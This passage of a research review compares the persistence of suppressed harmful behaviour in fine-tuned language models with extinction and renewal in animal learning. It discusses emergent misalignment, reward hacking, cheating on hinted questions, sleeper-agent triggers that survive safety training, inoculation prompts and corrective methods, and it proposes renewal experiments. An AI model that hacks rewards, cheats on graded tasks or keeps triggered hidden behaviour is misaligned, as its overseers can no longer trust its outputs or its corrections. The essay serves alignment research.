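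He and colleagues' figures allow a comparison with only the first of these baselines, the model's own earlier progress. This baseline is imperfect because the corrected model started from a lower cheating rate than the original, and the corrective training may have made any kind of cheating harder to learn. A better baseline would be a second copy of the original model that never learned to cheat but received the same corrective training. Both copies would then train on the same cheating examples. If they started from similar cheating rates and the one that had learned to cheat before learned faster, some trace of the old behaviour must have survived the correction.

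## What further fine-tuning does to suppressed behaviour

Developers and users often fine-tune a model again after its safety training, for example to improve its reasoning or adapt it to a particular job. To test whether a suppressed behaviour stays suppressed, researchers either train the model on that behaviour again, which resembles reacquisition in animals, or train it on unrelated material.

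In the classic relapse tests, the animal doesn't learn anything unrelated between extinction and test, so none of them exactly matches fine-tuning a model on unrelated material. A closer match would be to extinguish a rat's fear of a tone, teach the rat to run a maze, and then play the tone again.

Ordinary forgetting, the main alternative to the extinction explanation, could produce a relapse in either design. Forgetting should weaken any behaviour that depends on weights the new training changes, including harmful behaviour that nobody has corrected. Under extinction theory, the correction is more fragile than the original learning. Measuring what further training does to uncorrected harmful behaviour would therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

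### Relearning to cheat

He and colleagues used both designs on their cheating model. The hints in its training questions took several forms, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a line of grading code. The worked answers read like ordinary reasoning, with a short passage in the middle about noticing the hint and deciding to follow it.

The researchers corrected separate copies of this model by different methods, including their own, PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning). Once a model has mostly stopped cheating, ordinary reinforcement learning gives it little practice in recovering from a bad start. PEARL provides bad starts by collecting answers in which the model cheats and cutting them off at random points. The model then writes several continuations of each cut-off answer, and several answers from the question alone. GRPO's advantage formula compares only responses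 with the same starting point, and the reward depends only on the new text.

The table gives the cheating rates of GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs. The original model's rate was 26.1%.

| Correction | After correction | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on honest answers | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
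| Supervised training on recoveries from cut-off cheating | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | Not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL gave the lowest rates throughout. Supervised training on the same kind of cut-off answers did no better than training on honest answers alone, so seeing bad starts was not enough. PEARL had an advantage over GRPO because the model wrote up to three times as many responses per question with PEARL. In a later experiment with insecure code, the researchers gave GRPO the same number of responses. After 18,000 harmful examples, the misalignment rate was 1.5% with GRPO and 0.12% with PEARL.

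The smaller Qwen3-4B was an exception. After training on 500 cheating examples, the copy corrected by PEARL and the copy corrected by supervised training both cheated about 7.5% of the time, but after 2,000 the supervised copy cheated much less. He and colleagues point out that honest answers to hinted questions target the trigger directly. They found PEARL most useful when a behaviour has no single trigger.

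A half-finished cheating answer is part of the context from which the model generates its next word, so PEARL corrects the behaviour in more contexts. According to extinction theory, this should reduce relapse. But machine learning researchers would also expect more varied training to generalise better, so PEARL's success is weak evidence for the comparison with animals.

The rise of 30 points after supervised correction, compared with 44 points in the first training, does not establish that relearning was slow, because the model's weights were adjusted far fewer times in retraining. According to the appendices, the model first went through the examples three times in batches of 32, adjusting its weights after each batch, for a total of about 188 adjustments. In retraining, it went through them once in batches of 128, for a total of about 16.

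The corrected model therefore gained 30 points with less than a tenth of the adjustments. This comparison does not test the prediction of rapid reacquisition either, because He and colleagues do not report how much the original model cheated after its first 16 adjustments, and because an adjustment based on 128 examples is less noisy than one based on 32.

### Relearning from insecure code

A second experiment allows a better comparison. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws. This produced emergent misalignment: the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, and 29.5% fell below 30, the threshold for misalignment. There was no hint to target, so the researchers corrected the model with 500 general questions paired with safe,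 helpful answers. They then trained it on the insecure code again.

The row labelled "Base" in the results starts at 1.45%, whereas the misaligned model started at 29.5%. This row therefore almost certainly shows the original model being trained on the insecure code for the first time, under the same settings as the retraining.

| Model | Misaligned answers before the insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
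|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
| Corrected by supervised training | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| Corrected by GRPO after brief supervised training | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| Corrected by PEARL after brief supervised training | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |
| Corrected by self-recognition training | 5.23% | 14.12% | 19.92% | 25.68% |

Every corrected model in the table relearned more slowly than the original model learned, which is the opposite of rapid reacquisition. Scoring with a different judge model gave a similar result for supervised correction. After 18,000 examples, the original model went from 1.38% to 30.25%, and the corrected one went from 8.25% to 13.28%.

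This is evidence against the comparison between extinction and safety fine-tuning. Extinction theory predicts fast relearning when the new harmful examples look different from the corrective ones, and here the harmful examples were code while the corrective ones were general questions. However, the test questions were also general, so they may have acted as reminders of the correction.

Like the cheating experiment, this one did not include a model that received the same correction without misbehaving first. It therefore does not rule out that the 500 safety examples might slow the learning of misalignment in any model.

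The self-recognition row is a partial substitute because that method trains a model to pick out its own summaries of news articles and uses no safety examples. After this training, the model's rate rose by 20 points over 18,000 examples, compared with 25 for the original model. Most of the slowing in the other rows therefore probably comes from the safety examples. Even without them, relearning was no faster than first learning.

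### A trace of earlier training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, did find faster relearning when they trained small open models in three stages. In one experiment, a model learned to give harmful advice, then correct advice, then harmful advice again. In others, models learned safe answers, then unsafe answers, then safe answers again, or alternated between positive and negative film reviews.

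The researchers started the third stage from the point in the second at which the behaviour had returned to its level before the experiment. The match was within half a percentage point for safe answers and within three points for harmful advice. All models therefore showed the behaviour about equally often when relearning began, and the learning rate was the same in every stage. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model relearned. Huang and colleagues also report that relearning was faster than initial learning.

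The researchers then looked for a trace of the first stage in models that behaved alike, by measuring the probability Gemma-2-2B assigned to each token of the safe answers from that stage. In one run, the geometric mean of these probabilities was 25% before the experiment and 35% in the model with the longest first stage, even though unsafe training had since brought that model's rate of safe answers back to the starting level.

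Part of this trace may be style, because all the safe answers came from one model, Qwen3-8B. The trained model could have kept Qwen3-8B's phrasing without keeping any tendency to be safe. The trace was less regular for harmful advice, where it did not grow steadily with the length of the first stage.

Both results can be right because the two groups corrected their models differently. Huang and colleagues reversed harmful advice with correct advice and stopped once the model was back where it started. He and colleagues used general safety examples, which can themselves create resistance to relearning. Animals also typically relearn fast, but Bouton's rats relearned slowly after long extinction. Researchers could test whether the amount of correction matters in models by varying the length of the second stage and comparing how fast the models relearn.

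Models relearned safe answers faster after unsafe training, just as they relearned harmful ones faster after safety training. Faster relearning therefore does not show that harmful behaviour is harder to remove than other behaviour. Incomplete forgetting would leave a trace of the earlier behaviour after either kind of training.

### Training on unrelated data

Cheating rose slightly in the supervised copy of GPT-OSS-20B after the reasoning examples. This could be the old cheating returning, but the original model already followed some of the hints, so the correction may have been wearing off instead. He and colleagues did not test whether a model that had never learned to cheat would show the same rise after the same correction.

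The results for Qwen3-4B fit forgetting better than extinction. After correction with GRPO alone, the model still cheated 74.8% of the time. After the reasoning examples, it cheated 5.2% of the time, and its accuracy on questions without hints rose from 25.1% to 50.8%. Unrelated training thus removed a harmful behaviour that the correction had left in place, which extinction theory does not predict.

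The reasoning examples were not entirely neutral, though, because they were worked solutions to maths and coding problems, which gave the model practice in solving a question instead of copying a suggested answer. The copy corrected by supervised training went from 3.9% to 4.5%, and the copy corrected by PEARL went from 1.6% to 4.0%. All three copies ended close together and well below the original model's 19.8%, which suggests the reasoning examples had an effect of their own.

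Emergent misalignment did not return after the same kind of training. It fell from 3.62% to 0.88% in the supervised copy and did not rise by more than 0.13 percentage points in any copy. Unrelated training therefore partly restored one suppressed behaviour in one model and reduced or barely changed the others.

Safety training in general is less durable. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 report by Qi and colleagues that even ordinary instruction data, with no harmful content, could weaken a model's safeguards. Most developers do not publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own safety-trained models. They took Llama-2-7B before any safety training and fine-tuned it on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with different numbers of safety examples. They then trained the resulting models further on harmless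 data and measured how often they gave harmful responses to harmful requests.

| Safety examples | Harmful responses before further training | After training on general instructions | After training on summaries of chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000, chosen at random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

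Like the rats that had conditioning but no extinction, the model trained without safety examples is a control for measuring how much of the safety training survived. At first, the model trained on all the safety examples gave harmful responses 60 percentage points less often than the control. After fine-tuning on the general instructions, the difference was 23 points, so about three-fifths of the benefit had gone. With 1,000 safety examples, none of the benefit was left.

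Neither forgetting safety training nor relapsing after it can explain all of the harm. A larger model, Llama-2-13B, was given no safety examples, but its rate of harmful responses still rose from 71.0% to 85.0% after training on the summaries.

Hsiung and colleagues also chose some safety examples for their similarity to the later fine-tuning data, judged by the model's internal representations. Safety training was less durable when the two were similar. With 5,000 safety examples, Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 44.7% of the time after fine-tuning on the general instructions if the examples were similar to those instructions, and 39.7% if they were dissimilar. The largest difference after harmless training was 10.3 points, in the 13B model. With 1,000 examples, however, a random selection led to more harmful responses than the similar one after the general instructions (56.3% against 48.3%).

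Forgetting predicts this effect, because similar examples tend to change the same weights. So does the Rescorla–Wagner rule with context as a cue. Suppose a harmful subject pushes the model towards answering with a weight of 0.5, and safety training has given the question format a weight of −0.5 that cancels it. If the model then trains on harmless questions in that format and learns to answer all of them, the format's weight rises, and once it reaches 0 it no longer cancels the harmful subject's 0.5.

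The same thing happened in the reinstatement example, where shocks without the tone raised the weight of the extinction chamber. In this case "forgetting" and "relapse" are two names for the same change in the weights, so the similarity effect is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Why harmless training affects safety

It is not obvious why learning to summarise chats should change how a model answers harmful requests. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose an answer based on how fine-tuning moves through the space of possible weights. Each direction in this space is a particular combination of changes to the weights. For small changes, the damage to safe behaviour is approximately

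½(*λ*₁*d*₁² + *λ*₂*d*₂² + …)

where *d*ᵢ is how far the weights have moved in direction *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is how sensitive the model's safe answers are to movement in that direction. The researchers found that a few directions have high sensitivity and most have almost none.

This should make harmless training safe. If safe behaviour depends on a thousand directions out of a billion, a random change will on average have only a millionth of its squared length in those directions. But the direction of training changes as the weights move. After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by

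−*tg* + ½*t*²*h*

where *g* is the gradient at the start and *h* describes how the gradient changes along the path. Even if *g* has no component in a sensitive direction, *h* may have one. The movement in that direction then grows with *t*², and the damage, which depends on its square, grows with *t*⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. If *g* already points partly in a sensitive direction, the damage begins sooner and initially grows with *t*².

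Springer and colleagues tested part of this account on two small models and seven datasets. They scored each fine-tuned model by how far it had moved in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm, with one exception. The separation was not clear with LoRA, which reduces computation by training a small addition to the weights. They did not test the growth with *t*⁴, and measuring the relevant curvature still takes too much computation for models of this size.

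This theory of forgetting does not require any memory of earlier harmful behaviour, and it applies to any skill that depends on a few sensitive directions. It predicts only that safe answers become less likely, not what replaces them. Harmful answers are a plausible replacement if pretraining taught the model how to produce them and safety training left that knowledge in place.

Huang and colleagues describe the change in the model's answers instead of its weights. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token and training on one token does not directly affect the others. If *s* is the probability of a safe answer, one training step changes it by approximately

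Δ*s* = *ηs*(1 − *s*)[*D* − *sC*₁ + (1 − *s*)*C*₂]

Here *η* is the learning rate, and *D* is how much more the training data overlap with the model's safe answers than with its unsafe ones. *C*₁ and *C*₂ measure how concentrated the safe and unsafe answers are. For example, *C*₁ is 1 if the model always gives the same safe answer and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. The researchers call the terms containing *C*₁ and *C*₂ the rebound force.

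Suppose 90% of answers are safe, the new data are unrelated to both kinds of answer (*D* = 0), and *C*₂ is 0.1. With a single safe answer the expression in brackets is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. With ten it is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, so safety declines about eleven times more slowly.

To test this prediction, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe responses to the same harmful requests. The narrowest set used one fixed refusal, and the most varied used full answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster during further fine-tuning, whether the new data were unsafe or harmless. Because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same requests, the experiment doesn't show how widely the safe answers generalise.

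The formula has no term for an earlier state of the model, though the name "rebound" suggests a return to one. When *D* is 0 and both kinds of answer are equally concentrated, *s* moves towards one half, whatever the model did before. New training takes probability away from the answers that the model currently favours. This should weaken harmful behaviour as readily as safe behaviour, and in the experiments a few steps of training on correct advice sharply reduced harmful advice.

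That result counts against the idea that harmful behaviour is harder to undo than its correction, but it is not decisive. The researchers had used fine-tuning to teach the model to give harmful advice, and what a model learns about harm in pretraining might be much harder to undo.

### The claim that models drift back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining does have such an advantage. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. They consider a model trained on a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, and a small one, such as the safety examples. Adding a little new data makes the model compress both less well, but if the large dataset is *k* times the size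 of the small one, compression of the small one worsens about *k* times as fast.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so

*k*₁Δ*l*₁ = *k*₂Δ*l*₂

where *k* is a spring's stiffness and Δ*l* is how far it stretches. The size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness. If there were 100,000 times as much pretraining text as safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 100,000 times as fast.

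The theorem assumes that the model learns from all the data together. In practice, models are trained in stages, with pretraining first, then safety training, then further fine-tuning, and they tend to forget what they learned in earlier stages. The theorem explains why a small dataset has little influence in a mixture, but it does not show that fine-tuned weights are pulled back towards their pretrained values.

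Ji and colleagues report that, in their experiments, performance falls quickly under further fine-tuning until the model is near its pretrained behaviour, and then much more slowly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which draws on this work, summarises two more of the findings: models trained on more aligned data deteriorated faster when the researchers reversed the training, and larger models declined faster at first.

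A faster decline can happen without a special restoring force. Suppose each training step removes a tenth of the difference between a model's current behaviour and its pretrained behaviour. A model 40 points away will lose four points in the first step, and one 20 points away will lose two. The slowdown near pretrained behaviour is harder to explain as simple forgetting, because if the new data taught the opposite of safe behaviour, one might expect the model to continue past its pretrained level.

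Elasticity and extinction theory both give the first learning an advantage, but they predict different effects from more correction. In animals, longer extinction can reduce relapse and slow relearning, whereas elasticity implies that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. Hsiung and colleagues' results fit the animal research better. After training on general instructions, harmful responses rose by 29 points in the model given all the safety examples and by 35 points in the one given 1,000.

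Huang and colleagues add that a pull towards pretraining cannot by itself explain why models that behave alike keep different traces of their earlier fine-tuning. Such a pull could still exist.

A longer version of the cheating experiment could help distinguish between these explanations. If more unrelated training raised the supervised copy's cheating rate to the original model's 26% and no further, that would fit elasticity. A rate well above 26% would suggest that the learned cheating was returning, if a copy with the same correction but no training in cheating stayed lower. The 11.1% that He and colleagues measured after 6,000 examples fits either explanation, as well as ordinary forgetting.

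## Harmful behaviour that returns with its training context

He and colleagues changed the weights when they retrained their corrected models, so any relapse could simply mean that the new training had damaged the correction. Changing the prompt leaves the weights alone, so if a harmful behaviour disappears from ordinary conversations but returns when prompts resemble its training material, forgetting cannot explain the difference and renewal becomes more plausible.

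### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first described in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention any. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues measured this with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned.

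The size of the effect varies between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives misalignment rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) reports a rate of only 5.3% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B after training on insecure code.

The effect also depends on context. GPT-4o's rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The model had learned the behaviour more strongly for prompts like those in its training. This was not renewal, because nobody had yet suppressed the behaviour. Rats often show no such difference between contexts before extinction.

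A high rate in the training context after a correction therefore proves little. A better measure is the share of the behaviour that the correction removed in each context:

1 − *c* / *u*

Here *u* is the rate without the correction and *c* is the rate with it. Renewal requires this share to be smaller in the context of the harmful training than in the context of the correction.

### Mixing harmful and benign examples

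In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of preventing or correcting emergent misalignment. One was to mix the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in a single training set. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were misaligned. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt (instructions that precede a conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% without the system prompt and 31.2% with it.

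In another training set, made up of recipes, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were safe. After training on a version in which 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. On three questions reworded to mention seafood, fishing or the maritime industry, its rates of misaligned answers were between 1.4% and 8.7%.

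These results are closer to discrimination learning than to renewal, because the model saw harmful and benign examples side by side throughout training. It therefore had no established behaviour for the benign examples to suppress. A comparable animal experiment would alternate between two chambers, with the tone followed by shock in one and by nothing in the other. The rat would learn to freeze at the tone only in the first chamber, and freezing there would not be a relapse because it had never been suppressed.

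The best evidence for this interpretation comes from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), in which benign training examples made harmful behaviour more common. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. Each example had a system prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to general questions were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own answers to similar tasks, under a normal system prompt. After training on this mix, the rate was 15.7% under the grading prompt but only 4.5% under the normal one. When the benign examples were maths problems instead, the rate under the grading prompt was 6.0%.

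Extinction can leave a behaviour intact in its original context, but it should not strengthen it there. Discrimination learning can strengthen it, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Clarke and colleagues cite, shows. Suppose the type of task is a more noticeable cue than the system prompt, and its weight changes four times as fast. If every example is harmful, the two cues always occur together, and the task ends with a weight of 0.8 and the prompt with 0.2. A general question under the same prompt lacks the task cue, so the predicted response is only 0.2. Suppose the training data also includes benign examples with the same type of task but without the prompt. These lower the task's weight, and the harmful examples raise the sum of the two weights back to 1. Learning stops only when the task's weight is 0 and the prompt's is 1, so the prompt alone now produces the full response.

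Mai and Kaczér provide the figures needed to compare suppression across contexts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice about security, law or medicine, with or without general safety examples mixed in. They asked the eight questions after a sentence about the user's situation in that field, such as changing passwords at work. They also asked the questions, including some reformatted versions, without such a sentence.

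| Subject of the bad advice | Misaligned answers without the sentence: no safety examples → safety examples | Share removed | Misaligned answers with the sentence: no safety examples → safety examples | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 36.0% → 1.9% | 95% | 63.4% → 18.9% | 70% |
| Law | 37.7% → 2.9% | 92% | 69.5% → 41.9% | 40% |
| Medicine | 34.4% → 5.6% | 84% | 75.3% → 58.2% | 23% |

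The safety examples removed a much smaller share of the behaviour in the context of the bad advice. The true shares removed there may be even smaller, because counting only coherent answers inflates the rates with the sentence in the models that had no safety examples.

A sentence about an unrelated everyday situation had much less effect. With safety examples, the rates after such a sentence were 1.1% for security, 1.7% for law and 11.7% for medicine. Only the rate for medicine was higher than it was with no sentence added. This is a problem for the second prediction, that leaving the context of the correction is enough to bring a behaviour back.

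Mai and Kaczér attribute the effect to a spurious correlation, because the model saw the field's context only alongside bad answers. To test this, they copied sentences about users' situations from the bad-advice prompts into half of the safety examples, leaving the answers unchanged. The rates with the sentence fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Repeating the safety examples without such sentences did not help. Discrimination learning predicts this result, but so does extinction theory, because extinction in the original context should prevent ABA renewal.

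### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting also acts during the harmful training, not after it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They give every training example a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the prompt when they test or use the model. For insecure code, one prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models still wrote insecure code, but their broader misalignment almost disappeared.

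Tan and colleagues suggest that the system prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training has less to change. If a model gives a word in a bad answer a probability of 1%, the loss on that word, −log *p*, is 4.6. If the system prompt raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.7. This resembles blocking, with the system prompt as the cue that already predicts the outcome. The explanation fits their finding that a similar prompt with no mention of flawed code failed to prevent misalignment.

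Riché and Warncke (2026) point to another possible cause in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If the same prompt accompanies every training example, the model may learn to show the behaviour only when that prompt is present, even if the prompt's content is arbitrary. They found that rephrasing the inoculation prompts reduced this effect. Both explanations can be true, but the second predicts more clearly that restoring the prompt will restore the behaviour.

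Dubiński and colleagues found that harmful behaviour often returns with its training context. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared a distinctive format. Models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for their name in this format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. They excluded one model in which inoculation failed. Seven of the others gave the name at most 1% of the time without a system prompt, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%.

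The restored prompt reduced the rate to zero in models trained without inoculation, so the inoculated models were not simply following it. Some prompts with the opposite meaning, such as an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back. The results varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under that prompt and some paraphrases of it.

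In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the training answers, restoring the prompt made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the eight general questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the rate was 11.6%. In that case a prompt with the opposite meaning had no effect, so opposite prompts do not reliably trigger misalignment.

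A shared subject may explain why opposite prompts sometimes bring the behaviour back, since an instruction not to role-play is still about role-playing. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similarity of wording only partly predicts which prompts bring a behaviour back. Prompts are more likely to do so if they produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. However, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that three smaller models kept part of the protection even when the inoculation prompt was present.

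Inoculation prompting is an imperfect match for renewal, because no correction follows the harmful training. The animal equivalent is a rat that learns to fear a tone in one chamber and freezes less when it first hears the tone elsewhere. If the rat freezes again in the first chamber, this isn't renewal, because nothing had suppressed its fear.

### Correction after the harmful training

Dubiński and colleagues' third approach does follow the order of a renewal experiment. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 benign conversations, and tested it with and without the coding prompt. After 10,000 conversations, almost none of the answers without the prompt were misaligned. With the prompt, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, and most of these were answers to two of the eight questions. The rate for the original GPT-4o was 0%.

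This is weak support for renewal. The researchers took 100 answers to each question from each of three training runs, so a rate of 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400. They do not state the misalignment rate with coding prompts before the benign training, but a model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code reached 25.0%. If the starting rate was similar, the benign training removed about 98% of the misalignment in the coding context, so the correction carried over to the old context almost completely, unlike extinction in Charles and colleagues' rats.

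The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. After benign training, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, also gave more misaligned answers with the coding prompt. GPT-4o did the same after training on a different set of benign conversations.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to varying the contexts of harmful training and correction independently. Researchers made models misaligned by training them on bad answers in one type of task, such as tutoring, and then trained them on good answers in the same or a different type. Most combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it. If renewal were strong, correction in a different task should have left much more misalignment.

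MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Their models learned to hack rewards in reinforcement learning environments used for production models, and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training with chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent. The researchers called this context-dependent misalignment.

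Learning, suppression and test came in the right order here too, and the effect was large. But the agent tests differed from the safety training in their tasks as well as their surroundings, whereas a renewal experiment plays the same tone in both chambers. A correction that covers only chat questions may fail on agent tasks because it included nothing like them. A test of the fifth prediction has to avoid this problem with narrow data.

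Later studies of reward hacking suggest that the outcome depends on the model and the training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero after training that rewarded hacking, although results on other misalignment tests became slightly worse. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models were first trained on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, but they still became more misaligned when they learned to hack. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) rewarded models for completing tasks in ways that broke contextual rules. The violations carried over to new tasks, but so did the safe behaviour that the models learned in further training, which counts against the idea that suppression always generalises less than the behaviour it suppresses.

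Hubinger and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that safety training can miss a behaviour tied to a particular prompt. They deliberately trained models, which they called sleeper agents, to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appeared. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke it. Because the researchers had tied the behaviour to the trigger from the start, this is evidence that it persisted, not that it returned. Tan and colleagues later weakened the effect of a similar trigger with an inoculation prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" without identifying it. The experiments with mixed data have since shown that such a link can also form by accident.

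### What a renewal test would need

A proper test would start with a model that misbehaves after training in context A, which could be a system prompt or an answer format. The requests correspond to the tone, so their content would have to stay the same in every context. The researchers would then correct the model and test it without further training.

| Test | Harmful training | Correction | Test context | Compare with |
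|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | A | B | A | B |
| ABC | A | B | C | B |
| AAB | A | A | B | A |

The experiment also needs two control copies. One learns the harmful behaviour but receives no correction, which shows how much misbehaviour there is to return in each context. This matters most for ABC and AAB, because a behaviour that never spread to the test context cannot return there. The other copy receives the correction without the harmful training, in case the test context itself provokes bad answers. The renewal score would then be

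[*h*(test) − *h*(correction)] − [*n*(test) − *n*(correction)]

where *h* is the corrected model's rate of harmful answers and *n* is the rate of the copy that never had the harmful training. Suppose the corrected model's rates are 12% in the test context and 2% in the correction context, and the control copy's are 3% and 1%. The score is then 8 percentage points.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) shows how much such a control can change a conclusion about relapse after further training. Fine-tuning on harmless data made corrected models follow cues in the prompt more often, but it did the same to the original model. After the researchers subtracted the original model's increase, none of the methods they had tried on Gemma, one of their two models, showed a clear relapse.

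The harmful and corrective answers should also match in length and style. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. Researchers should also swap the roles of A and B for half of the models, since a coding format may affect answers differently from a chat format. Small effects also require many answers. Estimating a rate of 0.4% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 15,000.

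The experimenter may also vary something that the model does not treat as context. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* makes this point about pigeons in its title. Researchers should therefore use several new contexts in an ABC test and choose them before seeing any results.

Safety training resembles counterconditioning, so the model by Rajagopal and Polk can help predict the test's result. In their simulations, counterconditioning reduced ABA renewal only slightly compared with extinction, but reduced ABC renewal significantly. If their model applies, harmful behaviour should return mainly in its training context and much less in new ones. The weak effect of everyday sentences in Mai and Kaczér's experiment fits this prediction, although their safety examples came during the harmful training, not after it.

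Researchers have run ABA tests on simulated animals, including the network that showed renewal only with experience replay. In *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, a simulated agent learned to find a reward in a maze under white light, underwent extinction under blue light, and showed renewal when the white light returned. Qiao tested small transformers and found renewal within a single prompt.

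Nobody appears to have run all three tests on a fine-tuned language model, though nothing about the animal designs makes them impractical for this use. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) has already adapted an animal design in which two learners receive the same rewards but only one controls them. Dubiński and colleagues came closest to a full ABA test when they followed training on insecure code with benign conversations. A full test would mainly need a copy of GPT-4o trained on the benign conversations but not the insecure code, and far more answers per model.

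## Recordings inside brains and models

Relapse in an animal or a language model shows that some of the old learning survived, but not how much. Researchers can learn more by recording activity inside the brain or network, and by changing parts of it to see whether the old behaviour comes back.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Many studies begin with decoding, in which a researcher records internal activity and trains a simple classifier on it to tell, for example, toxic text from harmless text. In work on language models, this classifier is called a probe. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries information about toxicity, but that information may not affect what the network does. A doctor can tell from sweating skin that a patient is afraid, but drying the skin will not end the fear. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models,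 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found a wide range of such information. They caution that researchers must think carefully about what they can conclude from finding it.

Switching a component on or off gives stronger evidence than recording its activity. If switching it on brings a behaviour back, the component can produce the behaviour, though something else may normally do so. If switching it off stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on it in that test.

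Fast relearning does not by itself show that the original learning was still stored, because related knowledge also speeds learning. An Italian speaker will pick up Spanish quickly without having known any, and a model that knows chemistry may need only a few examples to learn a dangerous recipe it was never trained on. Behaviour that returns without retraining is stronger evidence. As Barad explains, renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery all occur without any new pairing of cue and outcome, so the original association must have survived. A relearning experiment can provide nearly as strong evidence if the researcher retrains a model on some of the suppressed material and tests it on the rest. If the rest returns too, the model had probably stored it, unless it could work out the answers from the retraining examples.

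### Fear and safety in the human brain

In *Neural reinstatement reveals divided organization of fear and extinction memories*, Hennings, McClay and colleagues (2021) looked for separate traces of fear and extinction in 24 healthy adults and 24 people with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They used the same kind of design as Laing and Dunsmoor, with pictures of animals and tools, but gave the next day's surprise memory test in a brain scanner.

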